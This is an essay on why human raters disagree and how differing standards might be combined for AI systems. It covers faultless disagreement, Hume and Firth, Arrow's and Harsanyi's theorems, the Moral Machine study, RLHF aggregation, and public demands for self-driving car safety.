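One pair of questions in the competition was "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" The four raters scored how close the questions were in meaning and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The two who gave negative scores may have wanted strict equivalence, since a person can see an alien craft without seeing an alien. The other two may have judged whether the questions were about the same topic. If so, the instructions were ambiguous, which could explain the scores without any difference in the raters' values.

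The simplest test for error is to ask the raters again. For one of the competition's datasets, four raters labeled 500 items and explained their labels, then all four judged whether each explanation was valid. If a rater rejects their own earlier explanation, they probably made an error. If raters who chose a different label accept the explanation, the item probably allows more than one reading.

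Researchers can test for ambiguity by defining the question more precisely and seeing whether the answers converge. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which giving raters a definition did little to improve agreement. This might mean the raters had different values, but the researchers who ran the study thought the definition needed to be clearer.

Disagreements that come from values should survive both tests and vary with what people care about. Gordon and colleagues mention research in which feminists, antiracism activists and amateurs all labelled hate speech differently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses statistics to divide the variation in labels by source: difficult items, lasting differences between raters, and particular pairs of raters who regularly agree or clash. In its case study, difficult items did not account for most of the disagreement, and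 much of it followed stable patterns between people. But a rater who misread the instructions from the start would also differ consistently from the others, so a stable pattern is not by itself evidence of a difference in values.

It matters why raters disagree, because only differences of value support relativism. A rater who made a slip was wrong by his own standard, and a system that disagreed with him may have been right. Such slips limit how often a system can agree with its raters, but it can be correct more often than that. If the question was ambiguous, two raters who gave different answers may both be right because they interpreted it differently. Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, note that philosophers call such disputes "merely verbal" and doubt that they are disagreements at all.

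Even when people disagree about values, the verdict on a decision does not always depend on who is judging. Two raters may agree about what a comment means and whom it insults, yet disagree about whether to hide it, because one thinks silencing a joke is worse than letting an insult through and the other thinks the reverse. They differ only in how much weight they give each error, and they can write those weights down. The case is harder when a rater judges a comment offensive by a standard she cannot state in a form that others could apply.

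### Can two people disagree without either being wrong?

In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well, and nothing either could learn would give her a reason to change her mind.

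There is a short argument that two people cannot disagree without one of them being mistaken. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something false, and if he is not, Olivia does. Believing something false is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. The same argument would apply to two raters who disagree about whether a comment is offensive.

Kölbel argues that believing Matisse is better than Picasso is different from believing that one prefers Matisse. If he believes on Monday that Matisse is better and changes his mind on Wednesday after looking at more paintings, he will say that his earlier belief was false. But it is still true that he preferred Matisse on Monday. He therefore thinks it changes the subject to say that Olivia and Felicity do not disagree because Olivia means only that she prefers Matisse and Felicity means only that she prefers Picasso.

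Kölbel instead revises the rule about mistakes. On his version, it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective, and people can have different perspectives on art or food. But if two people count the chairs in a room and get different totals, at least one of them has still miscounted, because the rules for counting chairs require everyone to get the same answer.

On John MacFarlane's view, the truth of a claim is relative to whoever is assessing it. *Relativism* (2011) illustrates this with a Vegemite sandwich that Joe calls tasty and Sasha cannot stand. Joe's claim is accurate as assessed by Joe but inaccurate as assessed by Sasha. If Joe later comes to hate Vegemite, he can rightly say that he was wrong. On the rival view, contextualism, the truth of Joe's claim depends on his taste when he spoke, so it stays correct even if his taste changes.

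The two views lead to different judgments of a machine's past decisions. Suppose a filter let through a word that hardly anyone minded five years ago and that most people now find offensive. If the standard at the time of the decision counts, the filter's decision was right and remains right. If the assessor's standard counts, today's judges can correctly call it an error. Engineers who test old software on new labels are in effect using the assessor's standard.

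### The objection that somebody is mistaken

Many philosophers think that the ordinary notion of truth can handle these cases. Iacona argues in *Faultless or Disagreement* that no dispute is both faultless and a real disagreement. For example, two wine experts each buy a €100 bottle, one prefers the Barolo and the other the Barbaresco, and they soon drop the subject. Neither is at fault, but they don't really disagree, because each has only reported a preference. Then a friend says that his €0.99 boxed wine is just as good as the Barolo. The experts argue with him because they think he is wrong, so this is a real disagreement but, in their opinion, not a faultless one.

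Iacona illustrates the difference with the sentence "This is better", said of a wine. It can mean "I like it more", or it can mean that the wine is better regardless of the speaker's taste. The distinction is useful when writing instructions for raters. "Does this comment offend you?" is about the rater's own reaction, so different answers can all be right. "Would this comment offend a typical reader?" has one correct answer, which a survey could estimate. If the instruction is only "label offensive comments", raters have to choose which question to answer, and the vote mixes answers to both.

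But some raters may say that they mean neither, and that the comment itself is offensive, whatever they or typical readers feel about it. Iacona would have to say that if two such raters disagree, one of them is wrong. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, finds this hard to believe about taste and humour, because people differ so much that most of them would have to be "taste-blind", as some people are colour-blind. Davies defends the idea that taste can be objective, at least in one setting where speakers do not judge the food simply by whether they like it. Professional raters who apply a company's written policy may be in a similar position, because their job is to set their own reactions aside.

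In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) offers a milder form of the objection. One party believes something false, but neither deserves blame because both followed the rules for forming beliefs. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* makes a similar argument about ethics. Something like this can clearly happen, since the doctor Jill could choose well and still not give the best drug. Kölbel replies that this account makes sense only when some evidence is missing, as it was for Jill. But two raters may both see the whole comment and its context. If neither has overlooked anything or reasoned badly, it is hard to see what makes one of them wrong. A believer in objective values can answer that people may be unable to detect some moral facts, but that would not help an engineer choose a label.

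Finding that a careful person disagrees is normally a reason to think again, and this creates a difficulty for relativists. *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement can never rationally require either party to revise a belief, so it lacks a feature people expect of disagreements. This suggests a practical test for labelling. If raters change their labels after hearing each other's reasons, and are not just giving in to pressure, at least part of their disagreement was about something one of them had missed.

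Both sides can accept the agreement ceiling, because it is arithmetic and holds whether or not the minority is mistaken. They differ about what it means to fall short of 100 per cent. If the minority is mistaken, a perfect system should disagree with them, but if nobody is mistaken, a system that gives everyone the same answer will be wrong by somebody's standard. A comment filter can sometimes avoid this by hiding a comment from one reader and showing it to another, but a self-driving taxi passing a school can travel at only one speed at a time, even if the parents outside and the passenger disagree about what it should be.

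## Whether personal standards can be combined into one for everyone

There are two main ways to get a single standard from people's differing ones. Idealisation means working out what people would think if they knew more and had no stake in the matter. Aggregation means combining their actual preferences by a rule, such as a vote.

### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume began with the relativist's argument that pleasure in a poem does not represent anything in the poem, so a thousand readers can each feel differently about it and all be right. But Hume thought that nobody accepts this when two works are very unequal. Someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would seem as mistaken as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain.

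In his example from *Don Quixote*, two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at both men until they empty the cask and find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Each man had tasted something real that the other had missed, so their joint verdict was better than either man's own.

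Hume's argument has four steps:

1. Human nature is uniform enough that certain qualities in a work please everyone whose faculties are in good order.
2. Most people's faculties are not. They miss fine details, lack practice, have too little to compare the work with, are prejudiced, or lack good sense.
3. A person with none of these defects responds to qualities that the work really has.
4. Where such people agree, their joint verdict is the standard, and anyone who feels differently is missing something.

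This would be circular if liking good works were the only sign of a good judge. Hume answered that whether a person has these merits is a question of fact. For instance, someone can test a palate by mixing a little of a known ingredient into a drink and seeing whether the taster notices. A company could screen raters similarly, by checking whether they notice a "not" that reverses the meaning of a comment. Prejudice and good sense are harder to test.

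Hume admitted that even true judges can differ because of their temperament or the customs of their country. A man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Where neither side is to blame for such a difference, "we seek in vain for a standard". His method can therefore rule out bad judgements, but sometimes more than one good judgement remains.

He was less tolerant about morality. He thought readers should overlook strange customs in an old poem, but that a poem has a real defect if it describes vicious conduct without disapproval. He added that people find it very hard to change their moral judgements. This difficulty may explain why they keep their moral standards, but it does not show that good judges would share them.

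### The ideal observer

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a similar standard for ethics in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his theory, to call an act wrong is to claim that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every non-moral fact, perceives everything, has no personal interest in the matter, is free of passion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made the definition circular.

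Applied to the taxi, the argument for a universal standard runs as follows:

1. The taxi drove too fast if any ideal observer would disapprove of its speed.
2. All ideal observers know the same facts, and none has a stake in the answer.
3. Observers who know the same facts and have no stake react in the same way.
4. So either all of them would disapprove or none would, and the question has one answer for everyone.

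The third premise is doubtful. The two bankers who agreed that an applicant had a 30 per cent chance of default still made different decisions, because they weighed the two kinds of error differently. Two ideal observers could likewise know exactly how many injuries a slower taxi would prevent and how much delay it would cause, and still disagree about whether the delay was worth it.

Defenders could add a trait, such as giving injuries the right weight, but that would make the definition circular again. They could also rely on the sixth trait and say that normal people have similar sympathies, but that psychological claim needs evidence. Or they could follow Hume and accept that some questions have no answer because ideal observers would disagree about them. This seems the most honest reply, but it gives up a universal standard in the cases where people most want one.

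*Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on a different point, arguing that it can explain genuine moral disagreement. Presumably this is because both sides make claims about the same observers, so they cannot both be right. This explains what they disagree about but leaves open whether the observers would agree with each other.

Nobody can consult an omniscient observer, but an operator could give a panel of ordinary people the relevant facts and exclude anyone with a stake in the decision. If the panel still disagreed, the operator would need a rule for combining its members' views.

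### A vote with no winner

Suppose a parent, a passenger and the driver behind have to choose what a taxi should do when it nears a school at the end of the school day. It could take a detour, drive past at 10 mph, or drive past at the speed limit. The parent wants it as far from the children as possible. The passenger likes a cautious ride but has no time for a detour. The driver behind wants the taxi to keep up with traffic or get off the road.

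| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Detour | Crawl | Speed limit |
| Passenger | Crawl | Speed limit | Detour |
| Driver behind | Speed limit | Detour | Crawl |

Two of the three prefer the detour to crawling, two prefer crawling to the speed limit, and two prefer the speed limit to the detour. Whatever the taxi does, a majority would rather it did something else. If they vote on two policies first and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

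In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule cannot fully solve this problem. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and proved that no rule meets all four of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
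- There is no one person whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting fails in the example because it does not produce a ranking. The Borda count produces one by giving each policy two points for each first place and one for each second place, and here all three policies tie on 3 points. But suppose the passenger comes to prefer the detour to the speed limit and still puts crawling first. The detour now has 4 points and crawling has 3, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better. The Borda count therefore breaks the third condition.

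The first condition is the easiest to relax. If people were choosing only between speeds, and each person liked a speed less the further it was from their favourite, there would be no cycle. The middle one of their favourite speeds would beat every other speed in a vote. The cycle in the example depends on the detour, which is not a point on the scale of speeds.

### Adding up what people want

Rankings also leave out how much people care. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used choices between gambles to measure this. Suppose the parent is indifferent between crawling for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the detour and a 10 per cent chance of the speed limit. If the detour is worth 1 to her and the speed limit 0, then crawling is worth 0.9.

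Harsanyi assumed that each person chooses consistently between gambles, as expected-utility theory requires, and that the group does too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group. From these assumptions he proved that, apart from a constant that never affects a choice, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

group utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

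The table gives illustrative utilities for the taxi example. The last three columns show the sum for different weights.

| Policy | Parent | Passenger | Driver | Equal weights | Driver counts 3 times | Parent counts 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | **10.5** |
| Crawl | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | **1.9** | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| Speed limit | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | **3.6** | 1.6 |

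The cycle is gone, but any of the three policies can still win, depending on the weights. Neither the theorem nor the gambles determine those weights. The gambles show where crawling falls between the parent's best and worst options, but not whether the difference between those two options matters more to her than the driver's matters to him. If she fears an injury to her child and he fears a minute's delay, most people would give her more weight, which requires comparing one person's gains with another's. Someone has to state these weights, just as someone has to state the weights on errors.

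The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the group chooses between gambles as an individual does. Suppose a machine must put one of two people at risk, and the sum of utilities is the same whichever it chooses. By Harsanyi's formula, tossing a coin is then no better than always choosing the same person, but many people think the coin is fairer. A defender of the formula can count unfair treatment as part of what makes an outcome bad for someone, but then the utilities have to include people's views about fairness as well as what happens to them.

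### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked people whom a self-driving car should harm when harm is unavoidable. Visitors to a website saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. More than two million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

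The strongest overall preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a group if its members were young than if they were old. They still spared the old about one time in four when choosing directly between the two, so even a strong average preference is far from unanimous. None of the six personal characteristics studied, including gender, income and politics, reversed any preference among the 492,921 users who answered a survey about themselves.

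Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. Users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in more unequal countries had a stronger preference for sparing people of high status.

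*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* describes the clusters as giving different weights to preferences that people everywhere shared. This lends some support to Firth's assumption that normal people have similar sympathies, but different weights can still lead to different decisions about the same crash. According to *The Relativistic Car*, a relativist would then have to accept that an action can be right for members of one culture and wrong for members of another. A universalist would have to hold that at least one culture was mistaken.

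The study's sample was self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as decisive. Some critics rejected the whole approach. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) calls it a "bizarre premise" that engineers should find out what public morality is and program cars to match. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) published a letter in *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

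In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the website gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent chose women. Of those who could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did so.

In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team said that the first two options used the word "kill" and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had run a second survey that reworded the third option to mention killing. Support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender. The team also published data from 585,531 users who had set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint.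 Most still favoured the young, but the most common choice on social status was now equal treatment. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier decisions, which may have influenced where the user left it. The answer on age seems to depend on how researchers ask the question, but very few people want cars to discriminate by gender or status when they can choose equal treatment.

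Combining the answers involves further choices. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used 51,122 users' decisions to divide the 100 seats of an imaginary parliament among six ethical principles, according to how well each principle fitted the decisions. The members then voted on dilemmas under three rules. The Borda count worked well on average, but the results depended heavily on how Kuilman and colleagues had formulated the principles. Under one principle, the car should save as many years of life as possible. They assumed that children were 10, old people were 60 and everyone would live to 85, so one child had as many years left as three old people together. If they had assumed 95 instead of 85, the three old people would have had 105 years left and the child 85.

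Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, made the more basic criticism that an algorithm is a policy, so the right question is what the world would be like if every car followed it. Someone facing a single crash might choose to save a baby over an old person. But if all cars did this, old people could not safely cross a supermarket car park where children were running about. A rule that spared only law-abiding pedestrians would in effect punish jaywalking with death.

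The car park example is exaggerated, because cars that can brake properly would seldom face such a choice. But cars also distribute smaller risks all day, for example by how much room they leave on each side, and a slight bias could add up over millions of trips. Jaques suggested guardrails, better crossings and clear sightlines to make the dilemmas rarer. For those that remain, she thought the fair rule might involve chance, as Diamond's objection also suggests.

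### Training one chatbot for many users

Chatbot developers combine people's preferences on a large scale. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. Engineers use all the comparisons to fit a single reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person this model represents a "mythical user".

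They assume that each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and that a user prefers response x to response y with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where a higher β means that choices follow utilities more reliably. Suppose β is 5. Six users out of ten value the first response at 0.4 and the second at 0, while the other four value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The second response has the higher average utility, 0.40 against 0.24, but the first wins 53 per cent of comparisons. A user with a gap of 0.4 already picks the favourite 88 per cent of the time, and a gap of 1 raises this only to 99 per cent. The comparisons therefore hardly show how much more the minority cares.

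Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. The example gives a ratio of 0.40/0.24, or about 1.7. If each user makes only one comparison, they proved, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 5, this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40 per cent of the average utility they could have had.

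An alternative, Nash Learning from Human Feedback, essentially achieves this minimum. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. In the taxi example, it would choose each of the three policies a third of the time. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this minimum. If the chatbot must also stay close to its original version, as developers usually require, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing the pairs.

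These are worst cases and do not measure how much real users lose. The calculation also puts everyone's utility on the same scale and uses the same β for all, which assumes the comparison between people that Harsanyi's theorem left open. As a result, a user who answers carelessly would look like one who barely cares which response they get.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives another reason for adding up people's rewards. Comparisons between options reveal only differences in reward, so one person's rewards fit the data equally well if a constant is added to all of them. The paper shows that a weighted sum, with or without a constant, is the only way of combining rewards that guarantees the same best policy whichever of these equivalent rewards engineers use. For example, suppose option A gives two people rewards of 1 and 4, and option B gives them 2 each. A rule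 that favours the worst-off person picks B. If engineers add 3 to both of the first person's rewards, A gives 4 and 4 and B gives 5 and 2, so the same rule picks A. The sum favours A both times. This supports the form of Harsanyi's formula, but again doesn't determine the weights.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible responses to each of a series of prompts. It compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the company's Model Spec, which describes how its chatbots should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

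The 80 per cent figure is hard to judge without knowing the agreement ceiling for these participants. OpenAI also chose the prompts, all participants could read English, and the model's earlier training on human preferences may have affected how it applied the document. The project looked for shared preferences and left participants' disagreements to future research.

### Fixed limits and personal settings

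One compromise is to fix a few limits for everyone and let people choose within them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such a system. Users cannot override its hard rules, which mostly forbid behaviour that is illegal or could contribute to catastrophe or physical harm. They can change defaults such as tone, and an explicit instruction overrides even the default of objectivity.

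Applying each person's own standard works well when a choice mainly affects that person. If one user wants blunt answers and another wants gentle ones, both can have what they want, and nobody has to decide which style is better. There is also no need to compare their gains, since neither has to give anything up.

Letting people choose their own standards works badly when the choice puts others at risk. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found that Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians than British respondents. If every owner chose their own car's setting, a pedestrian's safety would depend on whose car was approaching, and the pedestrian would have had no say in the setting.

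Personal settings could leave owners worse off by their own standards. Suppose a self-protective setting reduces an owner's risk by 1 unit but adds 3 units of risk spread across everyone else. Each owner is safer choosing it, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each person avoids 1 unit of risk and takes on 3 from the others. People who cared only about their own safety would have a reason to vote for a rule against the setting.

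Someone still has to set the limits. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from across the company approves the final version. The company says that people can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely, but its staff are probably less varied than its users. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports a June 2023 exercise that asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe for the public. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them, but not to follow them.

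In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt the public's suggestions for rules with higher authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override. The company had reason to be cautious, because participants ranked responses to one prompt at a time and did not have to consider, for example, what would happen if millions of people used a chatbot for targeted political persuasion. This is Jaques's point about policies, but it supports asking the public about whole policies, with time to weigh the consequences, rather than giving them less say.

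People may also disagree about which choices affect others. Some regard sexual content written for an adult as a private matter, while others think it harms people who never see it. Letting each person choose their own setting cannot settle this, because they disagree about whether it should be a personal setting.

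## How good people require machines to be

People may agree about which mistakes a machine should avoid but disagree about how many are too many. Psychologists have studied how much error people will tolerate, first from computer aids for detection tasks and later from self-driving cars. They usually find that people want a machine to do better than a human in the same job. Whether this demand is sensible depends partly on why people make it.

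### The perfect automation schema

In 2002, psychologists proposed that people have a "perfect automation schema", meaning that they come to a new machine expecting it never to fail. They were trying to explain an odd result from experiments in which nearly 275 students at Cameron University did a visual detection task with help from a machine or a person. The students said they favoured the machine, yet they were more likely to ignore its help than a person's. The schema would explain both findings, because someone who expects perfection will rate a machine highly at first, then give up on it after a mistake they would excuse in a person.

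Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, wrote a questionnaire to measure how strongly a person holds the perfect automation schema. One part measures high expectations of automation, and the other measures all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. A person could score high on one part and low on the other. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, describe the all-or-none part as low forgiveness after a failure. Low forgiveness is a reaction to machines rather than a belief about how they work, so evidence about how machines fail might do less to change it.

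An all-or-none standard suits some machines. A pocket calculator that gets a sum wrong has a fault and will probably get the same sum wrong again. One failure proves that a program has a fault, but it is weak evidence of how often the program will fail, which is what matters for a system that nobody expected to be perfect. Someone who judged weather forecasts by the calculator's standard would abandon a good forecaster after one mistake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Willison (2024), point out that weather forecasting and fraud detection are useful as long as they improve on earlier methods. But people expect AI in consumer products to behave like ordinary software.

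A machine can be far from perfect and still help people. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cites earlier reviews in which automated aids began to improve people's performance at about 70 per cent reliability, but warns that this figure is an average across very different tasks. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, studied people working with aids that were 93 per cent reliable, and note that people with automated aids often do worse than they would if they combined the machine's advice with their own judgment in the statistically best way.

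The schema may not explain this waste. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that recent research has contradicted the earlier evidence for it.

### Seeing an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether a human's or a statistical algorithm's forecasts would determine their reward, in tasks such as predicting how well students would do. People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its errors, had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the human.

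"Algorithm Aversion" (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) argues that people avoid algorithms they have seen err because they lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. This goes beyond outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, because people hold the same bad result against a machine more than against a person.

Without evidence that the human forecaster was improving, the argument that people learn from mistakes while algorithms repeat them is a weak defense of participants who chose the worse forecaster. It could justify choosing a human who was only slightly less accurate than the algorithm and improving fast.

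### How much safer than a human driver

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, studied how safe 499 people in China required self-driving cars to be. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks and bus stations, so neither sample represents its country. About half of each sample were asked about self-driving cars and the rest about ordinary ones. Participants rated a series of risks, such as one person in every 10,000 dying in road crashes each year. They rated each risk as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable.

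Fewer people accept a risk as it becomes more frequent. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the risk that any given share of people would accept. Half of the Koreans accepted one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but only 0.22 from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.5. The table gives the average ratio over acceptance rates from 30 to 80 per cent.

| Type of harm | Times safer than human driving, South Korea | Times safer than human driving, China |
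|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Liu and his co-authors conclude from the results for deaths that people require self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75 to 80 per cent fewer deaths.

The respondents were also strict about human driving. South Korea's actual death rate was 8.5 per 100,000, more than eight times the level that half of the Korean respondents accepted from human drivers. In China the actual rate was about 90 times the accepted level. Taken literally, these answers mean that respondents found the roads they use every day unacceptably dangerous. They may have had trouble with very small numbers, and they faced no consequences for telling an interviewer that a death rate was unacceptable. The ratio between the rates accepted for machines and for human drivers is more informative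 than either rate alone, because both groups answered under the same conditions.

Liu, Wang and Vincent checked the ratio more directly with taxis. On a scale from 1 to 10, Korean students rated their willingness to ride at an average of 6.1 for a human taxi driver and 4.6 for a self-driving taxi with the same safety record as the average driver. When another 120 young Koreans read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe, their average was 5.6, not significantly different from the human driver's. They still reported more fear of the self-driving taxi, and the sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference in willingness.

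In the first survey in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative panel used a slider to set the minimum safety they would require before accepting a ride. Zero meant the average driver's accident rate and 100 meant no accidents. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver for Uber or Lyft. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver.

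A later online experiment with 1,925 people shows how much of the demand is specific to machines. On average, participants wanted a hired human driver to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent. The median driver is safer than 50 per cent, so participants wanted the hired driver to be 18 points above the median and the self-driving car to be another 11 points above that.

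### From "safer than a human" to "safer than me"

When people hear that a car is "safer than a human", they may ask whether it is safer than they are. In the first American survey, Shariff and colleagues also asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent. The median answer was 66 per cent. Someone who gives that answer believes their own accident rate is 34 per cent of the average. To them, a car with 90 per cent of the average rate would seem more than two and a half times as dangerous as driving themselves.

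Psychologists call people's tendency to overrate themselves the better-than-average effect. The answer of 66 per cent does not prove it, because most drivers can be safer than the average if a few are very bad. Suppose nine drivers have one accident each in ten years and a tenth driver has 11. The average is two, so nine of the ten are twice as safe as the average. But when Shariff and colleagues asked another 896 Americans to rank themselves among the country's drivers, the median answer was that they were safer than 76 per cent of them. Many must have been wrong, because no more than half of all drivers can be in the safer half.

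The ten drivers also show why a careful person might reasonably refuse a car that is safer than average. A car 10 per cent safer than the drivers' average would have 1.8 accidents in ten years.

| Who switches to the car | Accidents among all ten in ten years |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 |
| One careful driver | 20.8 |
| The reckless driver | 10.8 |
| All ten | 18 |

The reckless driver should switch to the self-driving car at once, but each careful driver would have nearly twice as many accidents in it. A pedestrian, though, cannot choose who drives past her, so she should compare the car with the drivers it would replace. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, cite an earlier study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

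"Safer than me" is a different standard for each person. Two people can agree on how safe a car is and still give opposite answers, because each compares it with their own driving. With complete accident records, someone else could check both answers. But most people have only their own opinion of their driving, which surveys suggest is often too high.

Rafe and Das also cite a 2024 study by Agarwal and De Freitas, which found that Americans want less automation for themselves than for other people because they rate their own driving more highly, not because they think the machine would drive others better. This fits the idea that people apply the standard "safer than me" when they decide for themselves.

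In their online experiment, Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants about the better-than-average effect, using driving as an example. These participants ranked their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and required less of human drivers, but what they required of self-driving cars did not change significantly. People who think highly of their own driving do require more of self-driving cars, but lowering their opinion of themselves may not reduce what they require. Some respondents may simply give high numbers to any question about safety.

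If people compare machines with the drivers around them, bad local driving should make machines look better. Rafe and Das tested this using a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024. Respondents rated how serious six local problems were, including speeding and phone use at the wheel. They also judged whether AI would be better or worse than a human at driving someone from one place to another.

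Among people with the same general attitude to AI, those who were one unit more concerned about local driving rated AI driving 0.037 points higher on a four-point scale, on average. But people who worried more about local driving were also warier of AI in general, which lowered their ratings by 0.025 points. This left a net effect of 0.012 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Even the small positive link may have little to do with driving, since concern about local driving was more strongly linked to favourable views of AI as a news writer. The survey was also taken at a single time, so it cannot show causation. Still, when people judge a machine, they are probably not comparing it with the bad drivers near them.

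### Bias or reasonable caution

The case for calling the higher demand a harmful bias is that waiting would lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 projection by Kalra and Groves at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They projected that allowing the cars earlier would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years, partly because early use would help engineers improve them. Someone who believes the projection and wants the fewest deaths has no good reason to wait.

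The projection depends on people using the cars, and Liu, Wang and Vincent warn that early crashes could deter them. A lenient rule might then save fewer lives than a strict one. This is a good reason for a regulator to consider public reactions, but it does not show that the reactions are sensible.

The forecasting experiments give the clearest evidence of bias. Participants had a reward at stake and nobody's safety was at risk, yet some of them still chose the forecaster they had seen do worse, which was a mistake by their own aims. Firms may make the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors.

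An experiment with vaccines, described by Shariff and colleagues, is harder to interpret. Koehler and Gershoff offered people one vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working and another with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. People chose the less effective one. This makes sense only if the harm would be at least 100 times as bad as going unprotected. Someone unlikely to meet the disease might think so. Anyone else who chose it accepted a larger danger to avoid being harmed by something meant to protect them.

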